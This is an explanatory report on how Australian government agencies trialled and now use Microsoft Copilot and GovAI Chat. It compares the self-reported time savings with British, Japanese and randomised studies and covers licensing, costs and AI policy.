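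The researchers described a "productivity paradox", in which people saved time by automating a task but often lost it again checking and correcting the result. The interviews are good evidence that this happened to some people, but they can't show how often it happened or how much time people lost. The researchers also said that Copilot brought "measurable improvements" in summarising meetings and drafting emails, but they had no measurements to support this.

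The interviewers came from the IT department that was running the trial. CSIRO did this to keep participants anonymous to the researchers, but some people may have been reluctant to criticise Copilot to the staff responsible for it. At least one participant did criticise it, calling it "kind of useless" for almost anything except transcribing meetings.

Brookes reported in *‘Kind of useless’* that these results complicated CSIRO's decision about wider use. The researchers expected more independent AI agents to overtake Copilot and its competitors soon, according to iTnews' *CSIRO looks to next-gen AI agents to fulfil 'copilot' promise*. Their interviews covered only Copilot as it was in 2024, so this was a forecast rather than a finding of the study.

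### The tax office, Home Affairs and other agencies

Much less is public about the other agencies' studies. *Appendix E*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), lists four internal reports that the main evaluation drew on. They came from CSIRO, the Australian Taxation Office, the Department of Home Affairs and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The DTA quoted only a few results from each.

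The tax office found that Copilot saved the most time on data visualisation, at nearly an hour, but that the largest proportional savings were in preparing minutes, summarising information and making slides, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA didn't explain how the tax office worked out these savings or how many people it studied. If the office timed people at work, its study would be more informative than the surveys, but it may have just asked them how much time they saved.

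The title of the Home Affairs report, *Copilot Hackathon*, suggests that staff tried the tool at an organised event. They thought Copilot might save time on taking minutes, transcribing and writing up action items, but found it unreliable at matching information to its sources. The Digital Transformation Agency gave no figures for either result.

The industry department's study was the midway survey on editing and on keeping Copilot, so its results were also matters of opinion.

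Copilot was a poor fit for some agencies. iTnews reported that the Australian Bureau of Statistics ran separate trials of generative AI because it kept most of its data outside Microsoft 365, where Copilot couldn't reach it. A statistician there could have used Copilot to summarise a meeting, but not to work with most of the bureau's data.

### Whether any agency measured the work

Treasury came closest to an outside check by surveying managers, but the managers were also giving opinions. ACE recommended that future studies also use more objective evidence, such as document readability scores. It advised against relying on the "productivity" scores that Microsoft's software generates for individual users, which it considered irrelevant to Treasury's work. Readability scores are also limited, because they don't measure whether a brief is accurate.

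ACE also suggested testing generative AI in an experiment once staff were used to it. CSIRO had already run one alongside its surveys and interviews, but Bano and colleagues' paper mentions it only briefly and doesn't report its results.

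## What have trials elsewhere found?

In trials outside Australia, staff mostly estimated that AI assistants for general office work saved them between 20 and 45 minutes a day. Stronger studies suggest that at least some of this saving is real, but they haven't shown that offices produce more as a result.

Most of these trials relied on users' own estimates, as the Australian one did. A few also timed people at work, surveyed staff without Copilot, or gave out licences by lottery. Timing people shows whether their estimates are wrong. Surveying staff without Copilot shows whether their work changed too, and a lottery also keeps most of the licences from going to keen staff.

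### Surveys of users

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the British civil service ran a much larger trial than Australia's. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 12 government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. The 7,115 who answered a survey towards the end estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

This survey had one clear advantage over the Australian one, because it asked people for their total daily time saving. The options ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. To calculate the average, the Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. This stops a few exaggerated answers from raising the average, but understates the saving of anyone who really gained more than an hour. About 17 per cent of respondents noticed no clear saving,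 and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

People also estimated their savings on particular tasks, including 24 minutes on drafting documents, 19 on presentations and 9 on scheduling meetings. These three add up to 52 minutes, twice the reported total of 26. The Australian answers had the same problem on a larger scale. People seem to give higher figures when they think about one task at a time, so the reported total is probably a better guide than adding up the task estimates.

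The Government Digital Service calculated that saving 26 minutes a day would come to 13 working days a year. That is right for someone who works about 225 days of seven and a half hours and saves 26 minutes on each. The figure is less certain for the whole trial, because only 36 per cent of participants answered the survey. If the others saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes. The true average is higher than that, since around 80 per cent of licence holders used Copilot at least once in any 30 days, but people who used it only once a month can't have saved much.

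The savings were similar across most grades and professions. Policy staff had more difficulty than others because Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly. The professions least familiar with AI tools saved the least time.

In October 2025 the British government announced that a Copilot trial involving more than 30,000 National Health Service (NHS) staff had saved them an average of 43 minutes a day. Like the 26 minutes for civil servants, this figure came from users' estimates, without a comparison group. Health workers may have more routine paperwork than civil servants, but the gap could also come from differences in the questions or in who answered them.

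Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports a still higher British figure of nearly an hour a day, but for a different kind of work. The technology minister's comments on the result were about engineers, and the time saved writing software is a poor guide to the time saved writing briefs.

### Japan's survey of its own assistant

Japan's Digital Agency has built an AI assistant called Gennai for government staff. The agency's outline of the project, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), announced a trial with about 180,000 staff from May 2026. Gennai is a different product from Copilot and two years newer than the one in the Australian trial, so it offers some indication of whether more recent tools bring larger savings.

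The agency surveyed staff between 21 August and 18 September 2026 and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026), a news report on the survey, gives the answers of the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least once a week:

| Change in weekly working time | Share of users (%) | Value in the calculation (hours saved) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours or more saved | 3.2 | 10 |
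| 5–10 hours saved | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 3–5 hours saved | 10.9 | 4 |
| 1–3 hours saved | 35.1 | 2 |
| Almost no change | 34.6 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2 | 0 |
| 1–3 hours added | 0.6 | −2 |
| 3 hours or more added | 0.1 | −3 |

Multiplying each share by its value and adding the results gives the agency's average:

(0.032 × 10) + (0.052 × 7.5) + (0.109 × 4) + (0.351 × 2) − (0.006 × 2) − (0.001 × 3) ≈ 1.83 hours a week

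That is about 22 minutes per working day. Unlike the Australian evaluators, the agency let people report lost time and subtracted it. It also asked about a whole week, which suits people who use the tool only occasionally. But the 8.4 per cent who reported saving five hours or more account for nearly 40 per cent of the average.

The average also leaves out more than half of the 6,439 respondents, who rarely or never used Gennai or hadn't registered for it. If they saved no time, the average for all respondents was between 10 and 11 minutes a day. The most common reason they gave for not using Gennai was that they didn't know how, but 994 of them said they regularly used other AI services instead, so some may have saved time that way.

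One respondent worried in a written comment that work would pass from colleagues who couldn't or wouldn't use AI to those who could. Skilled users might then finish each task faster but still work a longer day, a problem that an average can hide.

Converted to minutes per working day, the survey results compare with Australia's as follows:

| Survey | Estimated saving (minutes per working day) | What it covers |
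|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 | About 60 | Each of two activities, with no total |
| British civil service, 2024 | 26 | Total for survey respondents |
| NHS, 2025 | 43 | Total for trial participants |
| Japan, 2026 | 22 | Total for people who used Gennai at least weekly |
| Japan, 2026 | 10–11 | All respondents, if the others saved nothing |

The totals are close enough to suggest that an hour a day is too high for the average office worker. Even 20 to 45 minutes may be too high, because enthusiastic volunteers could have raised all the totals.

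### Diaries and timed tasks at the business department

Britain's Department for Business and Trade tried to examine the work itself more directly. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers a trial of 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. About 70 per cent went to volunteers, and the department gave the rest to randomly chosen staff.

Participants kept a diary for one week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The second figure was still a guess, but it was about a specific task they had just done. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent.

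The diaries also included two questions that most surveys leave out: whether the person had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If the output went unused, or the task was an extra one, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This changed the results a great deal:

| Task | Diary entries | Hours saved per task, before adjustment | After adjustment |
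|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

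These savings are per task, but a daily figure can be estimated from the number of diary entries. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by its number of entries, then adding the results, gives roughly 1,390 hours saved over the week before adjustment and 610 hours after. Across 300 people and five days, that is about 56 minutes per person per day before adjustment and 25 minutes after. Both daily figures could be off by about three minutes because the department rounded its averages, and the unadjusted figure leaves out one minor type of task.

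The unadjusted diaries show savings of close to an hour a day, but subtracting abandoned output and extra work removes more than half of that. The Australian survey didn't ask about either. Its respondents may have allowed for both anyway, but someone who remembers how fast Copilot made a set of slides could easily forget that she never used them.

The adjustment arguably penalises extra tasks too heavily. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes having Copilot summarise a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted. The department's method counts this as ten minutes lost, although her colleagues now have a useful record.

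The savings were also uneven. For every type of task, the unadjusted savings clustered around zero, and a smaller number of large savings raised the average. The department removed some implausible entries after finding, for example, that people had combined several tasks or confused minutes with hours.

To check the diaries, the department had six Copilot users and five other staff do set tasks while an observer timed them. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

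| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot's results on the summaries are impressive, as it was both much faster and more accurate. The slides show why speed alone can mislead, since saving eight minutes is no help if someone then has to correct the contents. But only 11 people took part, so one slow reader or Excel expert could have changed any of these results. The department treated the results only as a supplement to the diaries.

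The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. It asked a small group of staff without Copilot whether colleagues in the pilot had become more productive, and they hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime.

The Department for Business and Trade said that productivity gains had not been a key aim of its Copilot evaluation and that it had collected little data on them. The evaluation could therefore have missed a modest gain. Even so, press reports have sometimes treated its results as a finding that Copilot doesn't raise productivity.

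Volunteers and staff given licences at random were about equally satisfied with Copilot, which suggests that the volunteers' enthusiasm didn't explain the good ratings. However, only about 54 of the 300 diaries came from the random group. Its members were roughly half as likely as volunteers to return a diary, and those with no interest in Copilot were probably the least likely to do so. The department also didn't compare how much time the two groups saved.

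### A comparison group at the work and pensions department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran the largest of these British studies to include staff without Copilot. It gave licences to 3,549 people between October 2024 and March 2025 and published the results in January 2026. All of them worked in corporate jobs. The study left out Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, so it has much the same gap as the Australian trial.

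In February 2025, 1,716 licence holders answered a survey. In March, the department surveyed staff without licences, choosing them at random from similar grades and business areas, and received 2,535 replies. People without Copilot can't say how much time it saved them. The department therefore compared how long the two groups spent each day on eight routine tasks, according to their own answers. (Its report sometimes describes this measure as time saved, but its formal definition refers to time spent.)

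This removes a weakness of all the surveys of users, because respondents don't have to imagine working without Copilot. It also accounts for changes that affected the whole department, although the two surveys ran a couple of weeks apart.

But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and these people were much keener on AI than the comparison group. The department used regression, a statistical method that estimates the difference between two groups while holding other characteristics constant. It added those characteristics step by step:

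| What the estimate allows for | Minutes saved a day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7–12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health | 11 | 9–14 |
| All of these and interest in AI | 19 | 17–22 |
| All of these and experience with AI tools | 19 | 17–22 |

Allowing for enthusiasm makes Copilot look better. The department's explanation is that people interested in AI tend to spend longer on these tasks in the first place, perhaps because they like to refine an email or search more widely. In a hypothetical case, keen staff spend 60 minutes on a task without Copilot and others spend 50. If Copilot saves the keen staff 20 minutes, they finish in 40, and a simple comparison with the others shows a saving of only ten minutes.

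That is plausible, but almost the whole increase from 11 to 19 minutes depends on how interested people were before the trial, which the department measured poorly. It didn't ask them until they had used Copilot for months, and those who had come to like it might have remembered being keener than they were. The confidence interval of 17 to 22 minutes doesn't cover this kind of error, so it seems safer to treat the result as somewhere between 10 and 19 minutes.

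There is also some doubt about what the 19 minutes refers to. DWP presents it as an average daily saving across the eight tasks, and many readers will take it as a total for the day. The estimates for the individual tasks suggest otherwise:

| Task | Minutes saved a day |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 26 |
| Writing emails | 25 |
| Summarising information | 24 |
| Producing or editing written material | 20 |
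| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

These add up to 155 minutes and average 19.4, so the 19 minutes looks like the average saving on each task. The closest Australian equivalent, the average across the nine activities in that survey, is about 42 minutes. The British figure is less than half that, though some of the difference could arise because the department counted each answer at the bottom of its range, recording "15 to 30 minutes" as 15.

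A total saving of 155 minutes a day is hard to believe, and the licence holders' own estimates were much lower. When the department asked them directly how much time Copilot saved them each day, 30 per cent said more than an hour, 33 per cent said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27 per cent said less than 30. Using midpoints and counting the top group as 60 minutes, as the Government Digital Service did, gives an average of about 37 minutes. Having a comparison group couldn't stop people misjudging how long they spend on tasks, because both groups had to estimate their own time.

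The department also settled its analysis plan before collecting any data, and it set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because it was running 11 main tests. The more tests researchers run, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance.

Licence holders also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than the comparison group on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. The second result hardly changed as the department accounted for more characteristics. But these are people's opinions of their own work, and they knew whether they had Copilot. The licences were due to expire in March, and 77 per cent of licence holders were extremely interested in keeping them. The department acknowledged that this could have made their answers more favourable.

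The three British civil service studies overlap because both departments took part in the cross-government trial. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate trials would provide.

### What a randomised trial found

The best evidence on Copilot comes from private firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) describes a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. A lottery decided which workers received Copilot, so enthusiasm couldn't explain a difference between the two groups. The researchers used activity records from Microsoft's applications to see how workers spent their time, instead of asking them.

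In the second half of the experiment, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, or 24 minutes per working day. About 80 per cent of the people offered Copilot used it, so the saving for each licence was closer to 19 minutes a day. Users also did less work outside normal hours.

The researchers didn't detect any change in the amount or mix of work people did. An earlier version of the paper reported that people seemed to finish documents somewhat faster but spent about as much time in meetings as before. One likely reason is that a worker can decide alone to read a summary of a long email thread, but everyone has to agree to shorten a meeting. The lottery gave Copilot to individuals, so the trial couldn't show what might happen if a whole team had it and reorganised its work.

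The activity records show the clearest saving in email, unlike the surveys. Australian participants reported saving about twice as much time on summarising and first drafts as on digital communication, and the British diaries recorded a saving of only 0.2 hours on an email. People may notice a two-page draft that appears in seconds more than a minute saved on each of 20 messages.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and the fourth was at Harvard Business School. Microsoft also supplied the data and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The lottery limited how much that interest could influence the results, and the researchers published findings that don't help sell licences, including the lack of any change in meetings. A replication by researchers with no connection to Microsoft would still be valuable.

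The records show how long someone spent on email but not whether the replies were any good. The experiment is also about as old as the Australian trial, and it tested Copilot as it was soon after launch. A private firm may get more or less from Copilot than a department where several people have to approve a letter.

### How well people estimate the time they save

The clearest warning about self-reported savings comes from software development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

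Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI.

METR's result doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, and METR's later work suggested that developers finish tasks faster with AI. In February 2026 it reported that its follow-up experiment had become hard to interpret, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. This introduced a new form of selection bias, because people are least willing to give up AI on the tasks where it helps most.

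People may keep misjudging how much time AI tools save them even after the tools stop slowing them down. The skilled people in the trial misjudged work they had just finished, while the Australian survey asked people to average their savings over months. Waiting for an AI tool can feel easier than doing the work, which may make the time seem shorter.

But the size of the error doesn't carry over to office work, so it would be wrong to subtract 39 percentage points from every public servant's estimate. The developers were experts on large, complicated projects, and the AI's work had to fit into code they already understood. An officer who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar 60-page report is in nearly the opposite position. In the business department's timed tasks, Copilot users finished their summaries in less than a third of the time other staff took.

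Some evidence suggests that people can both overestimate and underestimate the time Copilot saves. In the business department's diaries, users reported that Copilot saved time on data analysis, but the people the department observed were slower with Copilot. The adjusted diaries showed no time saved on slides, while the observed users made them almost eight minutes faster, though much less accurately. The six observed Copilot users had also kept diaries, but this is only a rough check because the group was so small and did set tasks.

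Surveys may also overstate how often people use Copilot. In the cross-government survey, 34 per cent of respondents said they used it in Teams every day. Microsoft's usage records for the business department, which took part in that trial, showed daily use in Teams by around 10 to 15 per cent of licence holders. Other departments may have used it more, but it is also likely that frequent users were more willing to answer the survey, or that some people who said "daily" meant "most weeks".

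The department's licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 53 minutes for the average holder to gain an hour a day. A good summary of a long report might save that much time, but rewording an email wouldn't.

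## How does the Australian Public Service use AI assistants now?

Copilot is the most common paid AI assistant in the federal government. Some agencies have bought thousands of licences, while others are still running pilots or give most staff only the more limited Copilot Chat. The government is also testing its own assistant, GovAI Chat, which gives public servants a choice of models from several companies.

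### Copilot licences and the Microsoft contract

In 2026, iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* counted about 29,000 paid Copilot licences across 67 federal bodies, based on their answers to questions from Senator Jane Hume. That is nearly four times the number of people in the 2024 trial. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade had more than 7,000 licences and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had more than 5,000, together over 40 per cent of the total.

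The full number is probably higher. Most federal bodies had not yet answered, and some that had reported AI subscriptions, covering at least 2,000 more licences, without naming the product. The count can't be turned into a share of the APS, because it includes organisations outside the public service, such as the electricity company Snowy Hydro. It also doesn't show how often people use their licences.

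Treasury's 2024 estimate implies a price of about A$600 per licence a year. At that price, 29,000 licences would cost roughly A$17 million a year. Agencies may now pay a different price, because a new agreement between the government and Microsoft began on 1 July 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says the agreement runs for five years and caps price increases. The cap is confidential, as the price of Copilot was during the trial.

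Agencies can buy Copilot under this agreement but don't have to, according to iTnews' *DTA signs sixth iteration of Microsoft licensing deal*. The previous agreement, which also covered Microsoft's other products, had cost more than A$1.2 billion since 2019. Microsoft has also promised A$1.55 million to train public servants, or about A$8 for each member of the APS.

### How agencies differ

Agencies have to publish statements about how they use AI. A website called the APS AI Tracker records changes to these statements, with summaries written by AI models. The summaries may contain mistakes, but readers can use the dates to follow what each agency has done.

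The Australian Electoral Commission changed its arrangements for AI several times in 2026. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission*, it had given all staff Copilot Chat by February. By the end of July it had finished its trial of the paid Copilot, let the participants keep it, and entered a selected group of staff in the GovAI Chat trial. By then it had also stopped mentioning a rule that staff must complete training before using Copilot, but in October it made AI training compulsory for everyone who uses its systems. That month it also removed a claim that Copilot speeds up high-volume tasks. The tracker gives no reason. The commission also ruled out using AI to decide who can vote or to count votes.

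The Department of Education had made Copilot Chat available to all staff by April 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*. In October it named the paid Copilot and GovAI Chat among its tools. It also used to state that it did not use AI for automated decision-making, but now states only that AI does not make final decisions. Staff can therefore use AI to help them reach a decision, which carries more risk than using it to edit an email.

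Other agencies have been slower to commit to Copilot. The Department of Social Services added the paid Copilot to its list of AI systems only in July 2026, two years after the government-wide trial ended, and described it as a pilot. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* also records a pilot of Copilot agents.

The Australian Digital Health Agency took part in the 2024 trial and then extended it to allow more evaluation, according to the statement reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*. This information may be out of date, because the statement is still dated February 2025, although the agency added a paragraph about its Chief AI Officer in October 2026.

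Treasury, which ran its own evaluation in 2024, has kept Copilot. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* lists the paid Copilot and Copilot Chat as endorsed products. Treasury also lets staff use some public AI tools.

A few agencies have built their own assistants. The Department of Veterans' Affairs tested CLIKChat, based on an OpenAI model, with 300 staff, according to iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*. The employment department developed Parlihelper, which summarises Senate hearings. A tool for one narrow job is easier to test than a general assistant, because the agency knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

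### Rules and training

The 2024 evaluation recommended that the APS keep monitoring the effects of generative AI, including those on its workforce. According to the Parliament of Australia, the DTA later told a parliamentary inquiry that the measures it was using to carry out the evaluation's recommendations included the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government.

The DTA updated this policy to version 2.0 in December 2025, and its requirements take effect in stages until April 2027. Each agency must make an official accountable for its use of AI, publish a transparency statement, set a strategic position on adopting AI, keep a register of its AI use cases, and train all its staff.

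A use case is a particular job for which an agency uses AI, such as drafting minutes. A list that the Department of Finance released under freedom of information law appears to be a register of use cases. Its entries include drafting executive committee minutes, writing public communications and reviewing budget proposals, each with a date and the grade of a responsible officer. Registering jobs is more useful than registering products, because one officer might use Copilot to reword an invitation and another to assess a budget proposal, where a mistake would matter far more.

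Johnson (2026) reported in February that researchers had found many agencies were not meeting the requirement to publish transparency statements. Even agencies that comply often leave out how many people use each tool. Those numbers first became available for a large part of the government in answers to Senator Hume's questions.

The policy mainly controls risk, while the government's other main document, the APS AI Plan, is meant to increase the use of AI. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, announced the plan on 12 November 2025, with 15 initiatives and A$225.2 million over four years. Nearly three-quarters of the money is for GovAI and GovAI Chat, based on figures in the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for Senate hearings in May.

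The plan requires agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer, a senior leader who promotes the use of AI. The accountable official remains responsible for governance and oversight. Giving the two jobs to different people helps because someone whose job is to increase adoption may be reluctant to stop a popular project. By 22 May 2026, ahead of a 30 June deadline, only 37 of the 104 non-corporate Commonwealth entities, a legal category that includes the departments, had told Finance of an appointment.

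The deadline for compulsory training is December 2026. More than 19,000 APS staff, or about one in ten, completed the central AI course between July 2025 and March 2026. Agencies can use other courses, so the number with some training is probably larger.

The plan also addresses the fear of job losses that some staff expressed during the trial. In the February version of its brief, the Department of Finance wrote that the government had "no intention of using AI to remove jobs" and that agencies would have to consult staff and unions about changes. Three months later, the Australian Public Service Commission and agencies were still discussing the detailed standards for this consultation.

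An older survey by the Community and Public Sector Union suggests why the government wanted clearer rules. Only 12 per cent of public servants reported using AI tools themselves, and individual workers rather than their agencies seemed to have initiated most use, according to IDM's *From the Border to the Sea, Govt. AI Uptake Revealed*.

### GovAI and GovAI Chat

GovAI is a shared AI platform run by the Department of Finance. It offers training to public servants, and agencies can use it to build AI applications or connect their systems to approved models. According to the Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026), the finance minister agreed to a limited pilot of the platform in April 2024, while the Copilot trial was still running. Fifty agencies tested GovAI in the first half of 2025, and Finance opened it to the rest of the APS that July.

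GovAI Chat is the platform's assistant. A public servant opens it in a web browser, chooses a model, and types a request or uploads a file. GovAI suggests using it to draft emails and briefs, summarise documents, organise meeting notes and look for trends in data.

Its published features do not include searching the user's emails, meetings and stored files, which makes it more like Copilot Chat than the paid Copilot. An officer who wants a brief based on last year's version has to find and upload it. This takes longer, but it avoids the outdated and wrongly shared files that Copilot's search sometimes turned up in 2024.

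The Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open* describes GovAI Chat as a way to use leading commercial models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a government environment. AAP's *Purpose built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* described it as "trained on government data", which seems to be a misunderstanding.

In May 2026, GovAI had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral that ran in Australia. In July, it added models from Google, Nvidia and other developers, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*.

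GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* warns agencies that keeping data in Australia can delay access to new models, because Finance needs specific agreements for models hosted there. The page's model list, which predates the July expansion, still includes GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3.5 when the 2024 trial began.

Finance is testing GovAI Chat in stages. The first trial, the alpha, ran from 28 April to 30 June 2026 and had room for 5,000 people. The beta began on 27 July with new models, better web search and better handling of long documents. Finance planned for up to 20,000 participants.

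Both trials have allowed only public information and information marked OFFICIAL, the label for routine government work. Staff at the Department of Education, for example, must not enter personal details or anything more sensitive. In May, Finance expected approval for PROTECTED information, a higher security classification, by the end of September, but by July the target was late 2026. Until then, many policy officers can't use GovAI Chat for some of their most important documents.

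GovAI gave no results from the alpha when it announced the beta. The OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026) lists what the trial may measure, including time saved, user satisfaction, confidence and how many users return. The number of returning users should be especially useful because it records what people do. The measure of time saved will have the same weakness as in 2024 if Finance relies on participants' own estimates.

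A comparison group would help, but the OECD's list does not include one. If more agencies want to join the beta than Finance can take at once, those still waiting could serve as one.

The results could affect further funding. The government has provided A$28.2 million for the first phase of GovAI and the trial of GovAI Chat. It has set aside another A$137.9 million for an expansion from November 2026 to June 2028, but Finance can't get this money until it presents a business case showing value for money.

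Finance has also considered replacing the assistant it is testing. In July 2026 it asked companies what they could offer as an alternative for about 200,000 users (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion*). Finance was requesting information and did not commit to buying anything.

These two numbers allow a rough comparison with Copilot. If the A$137.9 million paid for 200,000 users over all 20 months of the expansion, the annual cost per person would be:

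A$137.9 million ÷ 200,000 ÷ 20 × 12 ≈ A$414

That is less than the estimated A$600 for a Copilot licence, and the A$137.9 million would also have to pay for the rest of the GovAI platform. But the comparison assumes that everyone joins at the start and that the budget covers them all, and neither is certain. GovAI Chat also does less than the paid Copilot.

### Does GovAI reduce dependence on Microsoft?

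GovAI makes it easier to change models, but the government still depends heavily on Microsoft's other products. Participants in the 2024 trial had worried that agencies would stay with Copilot because it fitted their existing licences.

The model is the easiest part of GovAI to switch. Suppose a department has built a tool that sorts public submissions by topic, using a model from OpenAI. The tool sends each submission to GovAI's Model Brokerage service, which checks that the department has permission, passes the request to the model and returns the answer. If a model from Anthropic later does the job better, the department can ask for that instead, without negotiating a new contract. The department would still have to test the change, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

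GovAI Chat offers a similar choice to individual users. Finance also required any replacement for it to support models from more than one company.

But GovAI runs on cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and the brokerage has supplied OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft can therefore earn money even when a public servant uses GovAI Chat instead of Copilot. Agencies also still do most of their work in Word, Outlook and Teams. An officer who wants a summary of a Teams meeting will probably find it easier to use its built-in assistant than to copy a transcript into another application.

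Other companies' assistants have gained some users. The Attorney-General's Department has 652 paid licences for Google's Gemini Notebook, and the DTA has been comparing Claude and Gemini in a pilot with fewer than 20 licences. In April 2026 the government signed agreements to cooperate on AI with both Anthropic and Microsoft. Copilot still has far more known licences, though iTnews pointed out that it benefited from a government-wide trial that no rival received. Its lead may also come from convenience or usefulness, and the number of licences can't show which factor matters most.

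### Why the 2024 results may not apply to today's Copilot

Microsoft has added newer models, Excel features and agents since early 2024, so the trial's results no longer reliably show how Copilot performs. iTnews wrote that AI capabilities then and now "can't really be compared".

The time savings may not have grown as much as the software has improved. Better software may have fixed Copilot's own faults, such as those in Excel, but not the problems that came from the agencies. A better model can summarise last year's rules more clearly, but someone still has to notice that the rules have changed. It also can't summarise a meeting that the agency doesn't allow anyone to transcribe.

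Agents could save much more time than the 2024 version of Copilot, but their mistakes may also be harder to find. Suppose an officer asks an agent to find the latest spending figures, analyse them and write a two-page brief. She may save an afternoon if the agent does this correctly, but if it picks the wrong spreadsheet at the start, the analysis and the brief will both be wrong, however well written. She has to check each step, because reading the finished brief may not reveal the mistake.

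The alternative to a paid Copilot licence has also changed. Many participants in 2024 would have compared Copilot with having no AI assistant at work. Everyone at the Electoral Commission now has Copilot Chat. If an officer there would save 12 minutes a day with Copilot Chat and 20 with the paid version (both numbers are invented), the licence would add only eight minutes. The paid version could therefore have improved since 2024 and still be worth less to an agency whose staff already have a good substitute.

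New figures may eventually show how large these effects are. The Department of Finance is responsible for developing measures of AI adoption across the APS, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, but in May 2026 it was still designing and testing them. The Department of Education was still developing its own measures of quality and benefits in October. An agency that already gives everyone Copilot Chat could measure the effects sooner by running a randomised trial of the paid version.
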